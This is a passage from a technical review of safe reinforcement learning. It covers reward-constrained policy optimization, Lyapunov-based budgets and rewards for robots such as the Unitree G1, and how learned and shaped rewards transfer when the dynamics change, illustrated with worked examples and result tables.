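Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, combined the adjustable penalty with a critic that learns the value of r − λc. The critic updates fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest, so the policy can respond to each penalty before the penalty changes again. They proved that the method converges to a policy within the limit, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost is also within the limit.

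They tested it on six simulated robots with a 25% limit on average motor torque, meant to prolong motor life. The table gives the average torque and the reward after a million steps.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
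| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed penalty was too weak for the swimmer and the humanoid, but so strong that the half-cheetah earned no reward. Tessler and colleagues add that a fixed penalty suits only one stage of training, since a large penalty can outweigh the reward of an agent that still earns little.

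With the adjusted penalty, five robots finished close to the limit, three of them slightly above it. The walker met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with the adjusted one, so the adjustment itself must have interfered with learning.

ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a reproduction on the half-cheetah, again with PPO. The agent with the adjusted penalty walked forward within the torque limit, with results comparable to the original. Agents with tiny fixed penalties moved hectically and stumbled, and those with penalties of 10 or 100 applied no torque. But the useful range of penalties had shifted. In the original, a penalty of 0.1 stopped the robot, while in the reproduction the robot still earned about 1,500 at 39% torque with a penalty of 1. The multiplier therefore needed a higher learning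 rate than the policy, which breaks an assumption of the convergence proof. The printed code also subtracts a variable named after the multiplier where the formula subtracts the limit, though this may be only a naming slip.

### Scaling the reward by estimated risk

Limits can be hard to choose, and a badly chosen one can hold the agent to a poor policy. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, do without one. They train a second critic to estimate p, the discounted probability that the current policy will fail after a given action, and change the reward to

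- (1 − kp) × r if r is zero or positive
- kp × r if r is negative
- −C if the action leads to an unsafe state

where k sets how much the estimate counts. With k = 1 and p = 0.3, a reward of 10 shrinks to 7, so task reward is worth less where failure is likely.

Under the rule for negative rewards, a reward of −10 becomes −3 at p = 0.3 and disappears at p = 0, where the agent is safest. If the designer penalises energy use, or penalises each step to make the agent hurry, that penalty disappears there too. The shaping can therefore change parts of the task that have nothing to do with safety.

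Honari and colleagues derived a condition on k under which every safe action has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one. They assume that whether a state is unsafe does not depend on chance, and that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a known number of steps. They used ten steps for every task. The designer can then adjust the gap between the worst return from staying safe and the best return from failing. Smaller gaps produce bolder agents.

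They compared the method with six others, including Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, on seven simulated robot tasks in which any violation ended the episode. In two tasks it had both the fewest failures during training and the highest returns. In three it was much safer with similar returns, and in the other two it had higher returns and was nearly as safe as the safest method. But they chose the gap separately for each task. A bolder setting reduced violations for a walking robot, while a four-legged robot needed a more cautious one, so the method replaces choosing a limit with choosing a gap, which also needs tuning.

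### A cost budget for every state

An adjustable multiplier reacts only after the agent has exceeded the limit. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) sought to keep every policy within the limit throughout training. They adapted the Lyapunov function from control theory, where it measures distance from a target state and decreases along every trajectory of a stable system. In their method, the function L(s) limits the constraint cost that may still accumulate after the agent reaches state s. The function restricts which policies the agent may switch to and is not part of the reward.

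The budget is never negative, is zero when the episode ends and is at most d at the start. A new policy is admissible if, in every state,

c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

In words, the immediate cost plus the expected budget afterwards must fit into the present budget. Moving E[L(s′)] to the right gives c(s) ≤ L(s) − E[L(s′)]. Adding this up over an episode cancels all the budgets in between, just as potentials cancel in shaping, and leaves

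E[c(s₀) + c(s₁) + …] ≤ L(s₀) ≤ d

A check in each state therefore guarantees a limit on the whole episode.

The method builds the budget from a policy known to stay within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, and the known policy has an expected cost of 2 and episodes that last 30 steps on average. Spreading the unused 3 units evenly allows 0.1 extra cost per step. Within this allowance, the algorithm picks the policy that most improves the task return, then computes a new budget from that policy and repeats. Chow and colleagues proved that if the first policy stays within the limit, all later ones do too, and that the task return never gets worse. The result is optimal only if the starting policy is close enough to the best one, which is difficult to check.

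They tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles that each cost 1 to cross, where 5% of moves went in an unintended direction. When the algorithm was given the grid's rules, its policies always stayed within the limit and performed well. A Lagrangian method came close to the optimum on most grids but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. When agents learned by trial and error with neural networks, they started from random policies, so the theorem's starting condition did not hold. Once they had found a safe policy, all their later policies were also safe. Lagrangian agents often earned less reward and were more likely to break the limit during training.

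If no safe policy is available to start from, a designer can at least require that safety doesn't get worse. Berducci and Grosu's algorithm accepts an update only if a statistical test on past data gives 95% confidence that the new policy's expected cost is no higher than the old one's. On a pole-balancing task with a learning rate set ten times too high, cost swung widely under ordinary training, while training with the test improved steadily. When the learning rate was right, the test slowed learning. The 95% confidence applies to each update separately, so about five of every 100 accepted updates could still raise the expected cost.

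### What a limit on the average allows

All these limits apply to expected cost, which is an average over episodes. Suppose the designer of the three-policy robot requires an average safety score of at least 4. The balanced policy meets this limit and scores 4 on the task. But the robot can choose at random before each episode, following the reckless policy 60% of the time and the timid one otherwise. Its average safety score is then 0.4 × 10 = 4, and its average task score is 0.6 × 10 = 6. This mixture has the highest average task score of any policy within the limit, but it scores zero on safety in 60% of episodes.

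The multiplier leads to the same place. With a minimum of 4 on safety, the Lagrangian is task + λ(safety − 4), which gives

- 10 − 4λ for the reckless policy
- 4 for the balanced policy
- 6λ for the timid policy

The reckless policy is best when λ is below 1 and the timid one is best when λ is above 1, so the balanced policy is never the best here either. Suppose the agent finds the best policy after each change of λ. The reckless policy falls 4 short of the requirement, so each update raises λ by 4η until it passes 1. The timid policy exceeds the requirement by 6, so the next update lowers λ by 6η. The rises and falls balance when the agent is reckless 60% of the time. Over training, the agent meets the requirement on average, but its final policy depends on when training stops.

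The Lyapunov method does not prevent this either, because its budget also applies to expected cost. A lexicographic agent can avoid the mixture in this example. If the three policies are three actions in a single state, a tolerance of 6 on safety rules out the reckless action, and the agent takes the balanced one if its tolerance on the task is small. This works only because the agent evaluates each action separately. If the tolerance applied to the average return of whole policies, the mixture would satisfy it.

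One response is to limit how often bad episodes happen. In a simulated Mars rover task, Tessler and colleagues treated each crash as a failure, which ended the episode, and they limited the probability of failure, to 1% in one test. The three-policy robot could have a similar rule, for example that at most 10% of episodes may score below 4 on safety. Its best mixture would then be 10% reckless episodes and 90% balanced ones, with an average task score of 4.6. The rule would exclude the mixture with 60% reckless episodes. But it ignores how bad the worst episodes are, so a safety score of 0 counts the same as a 3.9.

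A stricter limit applies to the average of the worst episodes, called conditional value at risk. If the worst 10% of episodes must average at least 4, the best choice is to use the balanced policy in every episode. Mixing in even a few reckless episodes would pull that average below 4. This kind of limit can therefore make a compromise the best choice even when no weight or multiplier would.

Such limits are harder to learn because they depend on bad episodes, which are rare by design. If the limit concerns the worst 1% of episodes, only ten in a batch of 1,000 count towards it, and on a physical machine each of those ten might be an accident. Skalse and colleagues credit Chow and three co-authors with algorithms for both kinds of limit in 2017, and their own comparison included one that limits the probability of high cost. It did reasonably well on the grid but struggled to stay safe in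 the pole-balancing task, where the lexicographic agents and the methods that limited averages mostly succeeded.

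## Rewards built from Lyapunov functions

A system is stable around a target if it returns there after a disturbance, as when a walking robot recovers its gait after a push. Control engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function. Chow and colleagues used these functions to bound an agent's cumulative cost but did not include them in the reward. Other researchers build the reward itself from a Lyapunov function to encourage the agent to return to the target.

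### A quantity that shrinks at every step

Suppose x is a cart's distance from the middle of a track, with a sign for left or right, and the agent's action u is a push:

x′ = 1.2x + u

The cart's target is x = 0. If the agent does nothing, the cart's distance from the target grows by 20% at every step. If it follows the policy u = −0.7x, then x′ = 0.5x, and V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step. V is a Lyapunov function for the cart under this policy because it is zero at the target, and everywhere else it is positive and decreases at every step. Since V shrinks by a fixed proportion, we know without calculating the cart's path that it must approach 0 from any starting point.

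A control Lyapunov function, or CLF, doesn't depend on a particular policy. It only requires that in every state some available action makes V shrink. To get a definite speed, engineers ask for an action that achieves a given rate α between 0 and 1:

V(x′) − V(x) ≤ −αV(x)

Whether V = x² qualifies depends on how hard the agent can push. If pushes are limited to 2 in either direction, the strongest push at x = 10 only holds the cart in place, since 12 − 2 = 10. Beyond that point, the cart moves farther from the middle whatever the agent does. The agent can halve V at every step only if the cart starts within about 4.1 of the middle.

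### Two ways to use the same function

A designer can use −V as a potential. The shaping reward is then

F = V(x) − γV(x′)

The designer can also make V the thing the agent has to minimise. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the cost

ℓ = βV + ρ[ΔV + λV]₊

where ΔV is V(x′) − V(x), and the bracket counts only when its content is positive. The weight β penalises distance from the target, and ρ penalises a V that shrinks more slowly than the rate λ. (Here λ is a rate of shrinkage, not a multiplier.) A cost is a reward with its sign changed. The table compares three actions at x = 2, with γ = 0.99, β = ρ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

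| Push u | Next x | Shaping reward from the potential −V | Cost ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 1 | 3.01 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0 | 2.4 | −1.70 | 7.76 |

Both methods rank the three actions in the same order, but they differ over a whole episode. Suppose the task reward is −u², which only penalises effort, and the track has end stops at −10 and 10. The best policy is never to push, so the cart drifts to an end stop and stays there. With the potential, the discounted shaping rewards add up to V(x₀) = 4 for every policy. Never pushing returns 4 and bringing the cart back to the middle returns 4 minus the effort, so the best policy is still to let the cart drift.

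If the agent minimises ℓ instead, the optimal policy stabilises the cart. A cart resting against an end stop incurs an ℓ of 100 + 50 = 150 at every step. With pushes of up to 2, the agent can return the cart from position 2 to the middle in two steps, for a total ℓ of about 4.2.

The end stops keep the potential bounded, as the invariance theorem requires. On an endless track, V could grow faster than γ shrinks it, and the potential would then penalise drifting. If a fall ends the episode and the final potential is zero, −V, like other negative potentials, can reward a half-trained robot for falling.

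### Restricting the actions

The earliest work on Lyapunov functions for learning agents, Perkins and Barto's *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), restricted the agent's actions instead of changing its reward. The agent could choose only actions that lower a Lyapunov function L. If every action lowers L by at least Δ or reaches the target, the agent arrives within L/Δ steps, rounded up, even while it is still choosing at random.

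They tested this on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. A pendulum with an energy of exactly 2 will coast to the upright position, so L was 2 minus the energy. The safest agent could only switch between two controllers that always add energy. Other agents could use constant pushes as well, or constant pushes alone. For these agents, the learning problem ended once the pendulum had enough energy to coast. The last agent had to bring it upright itself, using constant pushes and a controller that balances it near the top. The table gives results from test trials over 25 runs, with a limit of 900 seconds per trial.

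| Actions available | Reached the goal, first ten tests | Average time, first ten tests | Average time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-adding only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-adding and constant pushes | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant pushes only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant pushes and balancing controller | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

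The restricted agent was reliable from the start but ended up slowest. A faster policy sometimes pushes against the pendulum's motion to turn it round sooner, but the restriction rules this out because it briefly lowers the energy. On a simulated three-joint arm, the restricted agent's final average cost was also higher, at 320 compared with 284 for the unrestricted agent. But its highest cost in a single test was 2,412, compared with 244,510 for the unrestricted agent.

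The agent in the second row had the same energy-adding controllers as the restricted agent but still timed out in some tests. Perkins and Barto concluded that the guarantee comes from forcing the agent to descend on V, and that making safe actions available isn't enough. Any method that works through the reward lacks this guarantee, because the agent can still choose an action that raises V.

### From potentials to a changed optimum

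Dong, Tang and Yuan (2020), in *Principled reward shaping for reinforcement learning via lyapunov stability theory*, used Lyapunov theory to shape the reward. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe this kind of shaping as a potential Φ = −V multiplied by a weight, where V is the Lyapunov function. The sign is easy to get wrong. In a worked example, the same review adds γV(x′) − V(x) to the reward, which would encourage the agent to move away from the target. This mistake would not change the optimal policy, but it would probably make learning harder.

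Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Self-adaptive LSAC-PID Approach based on Lyapunov Reward Shaping for Mobile Robots*, extended Dong and colleagues' approach without designing a separate V. They took the negative of the task reward as the Lyapunov function and added

λ(Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁/γ)

where λ is a weight. The agent receives an extra λRₜ at one step and loses the same discounted amount at the next, so nothing accumulates except from the last reward of an episode. This can speed up learning, and Yu and colleagues report faster convergence and steadier driving for a robot that follows a line. It doesn't make an unstable optimum stable. Their convergence argument also assumes that the reward never falls from one step to the next, which is false for any task that requires a detour. Olkin and colleagues object that the 2020 work applies ideas about stability to arbitrary rewards, without a true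 CLF for the system.

Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used a formula between the two uses of V. They added W(x′) − W(x) to an ordinary cost, where W is the designer's best guess at a CLF. Like Jeon and colleagues' humanoid reward, this leaves the discount factor out of the potential-based term. The result equals the correct term, γW(x′) − W(x), plus an ordinary cost of (1 − γ)W(x′), so W has more influence on the optimal policy when γ is lower. If γ = 1, the extra cost vanishes and the optimal policies are those of the original problem. If γ = 0, the agent minimises the immediate cost plus the next value of W and ignores all later costs.

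This matters because agents usually learn faster with a low discount factor, but the effort of stabilising may then outweigh its discounted benefit. If the cart's cost is x² + 10u², the optimal policy stabilises the cart only when γ is above about 0.59. Adding W = x² lowers this threshold to about 0.42. With W = 10x², the optimal policy is stable at every discount factor. Even at γ = 0, it moves the cart from x to 0.6x.

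Westenbroek and colleagues proved more generally that if every state has an action that lowers W by at least the immediate cost, the optimal policy stabilises the system for any γ, and so do somewhat suboptimal policies. A rougher W can still help, but the agent then has to look further ahead.

In simulation, they compared their cost with one that penalised only the distance from the desired motion. The table shows how many steps of experience training with each cost took to reach a similar tracking error.

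| Simulated robot | Ordinary cost | With W added |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot following a commanded speed | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| The same robot with an unknown load | 48,000 | 22,000 |
| Two-legged robot with all its masses doubled | not reached in 1.2 million | 40,000 |

They also trained on real machines, always starting from an existing controller and learning corrections to it. A Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, followed commanded speeds much better after five minutes of data. When it carried a load equal to a third of its mass, its tracking error fell by about two thirds after one minute of data.

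For a pole on a cart, Westenbroek and colleagues could not easily design W by hand, so they first trained an agent in simulation with γ = 0.999 and used its learned value function as W. The policy trained in simulation failed on the real machine. After 10 seconds of real data with γ = 0, it could swing the pole up, and after 20 seconds it did so reliably and recovered from pushes. This worked because the simulation, though wrong in its details, was roughly right about which states are closer to success. They say the method helps only if W is a reasonable guess.

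### Why the optimal policy is stable

Olkin and colleagues' theorem applies to the cost ℓ = βV + ρ[ΔV + λV]₊. It assumes that V lies between c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target. It also assumes that a known controller reduces V by at least a fraction λ at every step, and that an optimal policy exists with a finite, continuous cost. J*(x) is that policy's total discounted cost from state x.

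J* cannot be less than the cost of the first step, and no later cost is negative. Therefore

J*(x) ≥ βV(x)

For an upper bound, consider the known controller. It always shrinks V fast enough, so it never incurs the ρ penalty. Its cost after k steps is at most β(1 − λ)ᵏV(x). Discounting these costs and adding them up gives a geometric series, and the optimal policy can't do worse:

J*(x) ≤ βV(x) / (1 − γ(1 − λ))

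At x = 2, with β = 1, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, J* therefore lies between 4 and 7.92.

Next comes Bellman's equation for the optimal policy, J*(x) = ℓ + γJ*(x′). The immediate cost ℓ is at least βV(x), and by the upper bound, βV(x) is at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J*(x). Subtracting this from both sides leaves

γJ*(x′) ≤ γ(1 − λ)J*(x)

Dividing by γ shows that J* shrinks by the factor 1 − λ or faster at every step, so J* is itself a Lyapunov function for the system under the optimal policy.

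After k steps, J* is at most (1 − λ)ᵏ times its starting value. Using the lower bound at the end and the upper bound at the start turns this into a statement about V:

V(xₖ) ≤ (1 − λ)ᵏ V(x₀) / (1 − γ(1 − λ))

The bounds c₁ and c₂ then convert it into one about distance:

‖xₖ‖ ≤ √( c₂ / (c₁(1 − γ(1 − λ))) ) × (1 − λ)^(k/2) × ‖x₀‖

This is exponential stability: the distance stays below a curve that falls by a fixed proportion each step. For the cart, c₁ and c₂ are both 1, so by the formula, a cart that starts at 2 is within 0.09 of the middle after ten steps. With a smaller λ, the agent may let V rise along the way as long as J* keeps falling, a freedom that Perkins and Barto's restricted agent lacked. At λ = 0.1, the bound allows V to reach about eight times its starting value after the first step.

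The weight ρ on the penalty for slow shrinkage does not appear in any of these bounds. The proof relies only on the penalty never being negative and the known controller avoiding it, so it also holds with ρ = 0. The distance term βV makes the optimum stable. If the penalty is useful, it must be because it helps the agent learn by scoring each action immediately.

### Disturbances and imperfect policies

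No robot follows its equations exactly, so Olkin and colleagues extend the result to a system with a disturbance of limited size at each step. The optimal policy then brings the state exponentially fast into a region around the target and keeps it there. The size of the region depends on the largest disturbance. If at each step a policy moves the cart from x to 0.5x and the disturbance adds at most 0.1, the cart ends up within 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 of the middle. A weaker policy that moves it to 0.9x keeps it only within 1.

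A second corollary treats mistakes in a learned policy as disturbances. The same conclusion holds if the learned action never differs from the optimal one by more than a fixed amount and small changes in the action have limited effects on the next state. An error of up to 0.1 in the push on the cart has the same effect as an outside disturbance of 0.1.

Both corollaries apply only while the state stays in the region where the theorem holds. With pushes limited to 2, the cart can't recover from a shove that sends it past 10. The corollary about learned policies also needs a bound on the error in every state of the region, and a high average return doesn't provide one. In Wong and Campajola's trading game, for example, agents trained on a correct reward stayed inaccurate. This was apparent only because there was a formula for the best action, and no such formula exists for a humanoid robot.

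### When the guarantee lapses

The rewards used to train robots differ from the cost in the theorem. Learning algorithms work better when rewards stay within a limited range, and designers want to discourage violent movements. Olkin and colleagues therefore also analyse

R = β exp(−V/σ²) − ρ clip((ΔV + λV)/σ_d, 0, 1) − w‖u‖²

The first term is a bonus that is largest at the target, and σ² sets how quickly it fades with distance. The second is the penalty for slow shrinkage, in which σ_d sets the scale of the violation and the scaled value is capped at 1. The third penalises effort.

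Since β is the highest reward available, the corresponding cost is β − R, and its distance term is β(1 − exp(−V/σ²)). Near the target this is almost proportional to V. Further out it flattens, because losing the bonus can never cost more than β. For V up to some limit c̄, the distance term lies between ζ₋V and ζ₊V, where

ζ₊ = β/σ² and ζ₋ = ζ₊ exp(−c̄/σ²)

Suppose also that the effort of the known controller never costs more than c_reg × V. The proof then goes through as before, but J* shrinks by a different factor:

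q = (1/γ) × [1 − (1 − γ(1 − λ)) ζ₋/(ζ₊ + c_reg)]

The guarantee holds only if q is below 1. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and ζ₋ almost equal to ζ₊, q is 0.90 without an effort cost and 0.955 when c_reg equals ζ₊. It reaches 1 when c_reg is 9.9 times ζ₊, and at 12 times ζ₊ it is 1.002, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Even without an effort cost, the guarantee fails if the region includes values of V above about 2.4σ², because the bonus is too flat there. A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the limit on c_reg to about 100 times ζ₊, so how far ahead the agent looks matters here too, as it did with ordinary costs.

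When q is above 1, the optimal policy may be unstable, but isn't necessarily. Suppose the cart is on an endless track with γ = 0.99, β = 1, ρ = 0.2 and an effort penalty of 100u². An agent that makes no effort loses at most 1.2 per step, or 120 in total after discounting. Keeping a cart that starts at 2 from running away incurs an effort penalty of at least 172, so the optimal policy lets it run away. For a cart that starts at 0.1, the effort penalty is only about 0.43, and with σ = 1 the optimal policy brings the cart back. The optimal policy for a single reward can therefore recover from small disturbances but let the cart run away after large ones.

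### Walking with a heavy backpack

*CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) had already used a reward of this kind to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk. The target was a moving reference gait, which a planner computed for each commanded speed. V combined the robot's deviations from this gait in 21 quantities, such as the orientation of the pelvis and the position of the swinging foot, and in their velocities. Because V includes velocities, it can distinguish a foot that is returning to its intended path from one that is moving away.

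The reward gave a weight of 10 to the bonus for a small V and a weight of 2 to the penalty for V shrinking slowly. It also encouraged the robot to keep its standing foot still and lightly penalised torque, abrupt actions and overextended joints. The policy needed the reference gait and V only during training.

Li and colleagues compared Lyapunov-trained policies based on two planners with a baseline trained on a hand-tuned reward. The baseline reward had many terms, including ones for speed, posture, foot clearance, slipping and staying upright. In simulation, they shifted the torso's centre of mass horizontally by up to 5 centimetres in 50 random variations. The speed of the Lyapunov-trained policies varied much less than the baseline's. With an extra 8 kilograms on the torso, the Lyapunov-trained policies also kept closer to the commanded speed than the baseline did.

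Li and colleagues tested the real robot with an added 1.765 or 3.55 kilograms in a backpack. The policy trained with the more detailed planner walked almost exactly as before. The baseline got clearly worse, and with the heavier load it drifted off the course and hit a table. The Lyapunov-trained robot also walked continuously outdoors for a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres), over concrete, tiles and gentle ramps, without falling.

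These are good results for the method as a whole, but the baseline lacked both the reference gaits and the Lyapunov terms. Li and colleagues also ran a simulation that is more informative about the reward, in which they removed only the penalty for slow shrinkage. The policies trained with and without the penalty both followed the commanded speed reasonably well, but the one with it had a smaller steady error. This fits the theorem, where the distance term alone is enough for a stable optimum.

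### Running on a treadmill

Running is harder because both feet leave the ground. In *Chasing Stability*, Olkin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of robot to run with reference gaits between 1.1 and 3.0 metres per second. They halved the weight of the penalty for slow shrinkage, from 2 to 1, and added a penalty for touching the ground when both feet should be in the air. Outdoors, the robot stayed within 0.25 metres of a straight line once its gait had settled. While it ran on a treadmill at about 2.2 metres per second, the researchers threw dodgeballs at it and sent wooden planks towards its feet. The robot recovered from all six of the disturbances they show.

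The study's main numerical comparison is between two types of reference gait. Gaits that obeyed the robot's full dynamics reduced the tracking error by a factor of about 1.7 compared with gaits that ignored forces, with five training runs for each type at 3.3 metres per second. Both versions used the Lyapunov reward, so this improvement is not evidence for that reward. The experiments show that a robot trained this way can run and withstand some disturbances, but they don't show how it would perform with an ordinary tracking reward.

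In the 2026 theory paper, Olkin and colleagues checked the mathematics more closely by training a PPO agent to bring a point mass to rest at a target and testing it from 2,000 starting states. Every path stayed within the theoretical bound. They also trained a policy for the G1 humanoid that started from standing and converged to a regular walk. The theorem does not cover this case because a walking robot approaches a repeating motion instead of a point, and its velocity changes abruptly whenever a foot lands. The proof also does not account for PPO's use of random actions and a neural network in training.

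### Knowing the right function

The theorem requires V to be a CLF for the actual system. For the humanoids, the researchers derived V as if each joint or body part could be accelerated independently, which ignores how one limb moves another and the limits on how hard the feet can push. The approximation is sensible, and the robots walked and ran with it, but nobody has shown that the real robot always has an available action that decreases V. Kushwaha and Biron list a related open problem, which is that a Lyapunov function represented by a neural network may satisfy the conditions on the training data but violate them in states the robot reaches later.

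*Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) presents a shaping procedure that ensures the optimal policy meets requirements such as a maximum time to settle near the target. The procedure also lets designers assess whether any given policy meets these requirements, which they need to do because training may stop short of the optimum.

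Even a correct V and an optimal policy guarantee only that the robot reaches its target. Suppose V is the squared distance to a charging station 3 metres ahead, and people use a walkway in between. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, a 1-metre step straight ahead lowers V from 9 to 4 and incurs no penalty for slow shrinkage. A 1-metre step sideways, to take the safer route around the walkway, raises V to 10 and incurs a penalty of 1.9.

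Barrier functions, which mark out a safe region, can express the missing requirement. But Kushwaha and Biron point out that the barrier and Lyapunov conditions can conflict, so that no action both shrinks V and keeps the robot in the safe region. Designers who combine them often let the program relax the Lyapunov condition when this happens. The robot then stays off the walkway but may stop in front of it and never reach the charger.

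## Shaped rewards when conditions change

Conditions can change after training, for example because a wall moves or a robot breaks a leg. The operator can then keep the trained policy, which may no longer work, or retrain with the old shaped reward, which may no longer favour the right behaviour. The invariance theorem helps only with retraining, because it compares the best policies with and without shaping in the same environment. It does not predict how a trained policy will act in a different one.

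A potential is safe to use in retraining if the program computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the state the agent actually reaches. The proof that this shaping preserves the optimal policies holds for any transition probabilities, including the new ones, even if the potential is based on an old map. The proof no longer applies if the program instead stores a fixed shaping reward for each state and action, because that reward depends on where the action used to lead.

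### A potential frozen into the reward

Suppose an agent starts in state s, where going left leads to x and going right leads to y. Leaving y gives a task reward of 5, leaving x gives 0, and both end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer gives y a potential of 10 and every other state, including the final one, a potential of 0.

The shaped reward is then 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going right and 5 − 10 = −5 for leaving y. The total is 9 + 0.9 × (−5) = 4.5, the same as without shaping, because the potential at the start is 0. Going left returns 0, so the agent correctly goes right.

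Now suppose a repair swaps the two controls, so that left leads to y and right leads to x. The table compares the returns in the new environment.

| Action | Leads to | Task return | Return with the potential recomputed | Return with the frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | y | 4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Right | x | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The frozen reward still gives the agent 9 for going right, although going right no longer leads to y. If the agent goes left, it gets no bonus for reaching y but still loses 10 when it leaves y. A retrained agent therefore goes to x, and more training only makes it more likely to do so.

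A better potential doesn't solve this. With Φ = V*, which Zou and colleagues called optimal for learning efficiency, the frozen reward is 0 for going right and −4.5 for going left. After the swap, the agent still goes right because the frozen reward favors the actions that were correct in the old environment.

### Learning a reward that can move

Frozen potentials can also arise unintentionally. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from an expert's behaviour a reward that would explain it. Since shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the demonstrations fit a shaped reward as well as the original. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that such a reward can fail when the transition rules, or dynamics, change. They call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the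 same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics in that set.

Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier scores each step with

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping with a learned potential h. After training, the designer discards h and keeps g, which depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, if the true reward also depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals V* plus a constant. The constant in g is harmless if every episode has the same length. Otherwise it acts as a bonus or penalty for each step.

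The proof needs a condition on the environment. If two state-only rewards have the same optimal policy, they can differ only by an amount

b(s) = γE[f(s′)] − f(s)

for some function f of the state (not the classifier's score). Since b(s) is the same for every action, f must be equal in all the states that the agent could choose to enter from s. In the example, f(x) must equal f(y). If chains of such links connect all the states, f is constant everywhere and so is b. Fu and colleagues call this condition decomposability.

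They also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong, because a potential-based shaping term recomputed on actual transitions also depends on the next state, yet it preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. Their proof uses a reward that depends on state and action, which does fail when the dynamics change.

In their main experiments, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new agent in another. In a small maze, they moved the wall so that the agent had to go around its other side. Only the state-only version of their method reliably led agents to the goal, while rewards that also depended on the action led them along the old route, which was now blocked. In the other task, they shrank and disabled two of a simulated robot's four legs. An agent retrained with the state-only reward learned to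 turn around and crawl, scoring an average of 130 over five runs. The original policy scored −59 without retraining, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316.

A state-only reward can also lower performance when conditions stay the same. On a simulated half-cheetah, agents that imitated an expert scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one. One likely reason is that a reward that doesn't depend on actions cannot include a penalty for effort.

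### Doubts about the conditions

Later work found gaps in the theory. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an example with three states. Once the agent enters either outer state, it stays there, and from the middle state it moves to each of the three with equal probability. All the states are linked, but f need not be constant, because only its average over the next states matters. They proposed instead requiring that the matrix P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. This means there must be only one group of states that the agent can enter and never leave.

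A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), argued that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. It also showed that the condition almost always holds in large environments with random transition probabilities, and so attributed failures of transfer to the learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper gives some evidence for this, showing that SAC's bonus for varied actions leaves a trace of the old policy in the learned reward. In its five transfer tasks with mazes and four-legged robots, rewards learned with SAC worked poorly, while those learned with PPO worked well, especially when SAC trained the new agent.

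But the rank condition isn't sufficient either. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Since actions have no effect, the expert's behaviour is equally consistent with the opposite reward, even though this world satisfies both decomposability and the rank condition. If a designer uses the opposite reward to train an agent that can control where it goes, the agent will avoid state 1, which it should seek.

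Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used this world to criticise another condition, for learning from two experts with the same reward but different dynamics. They added a second world in which one action changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The condition holds for any β above 0, but if β is tiny, a finite set of demonstrations hardly distinguishes the true reward from its opposite. They therefore measured how much the two worlds differ, not just whether they differ. They proved that a reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different worlds transfers approximately to any dynamics, while a reward learned from one expert transfers only to slightly changed dynamics.

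The swapped controls show why a second expert helps. An expert who demonstrated the task after the swap would go left, which is inconsistent with the frozen reward.

### Dense and sparse rewards in unfamiliar conditions

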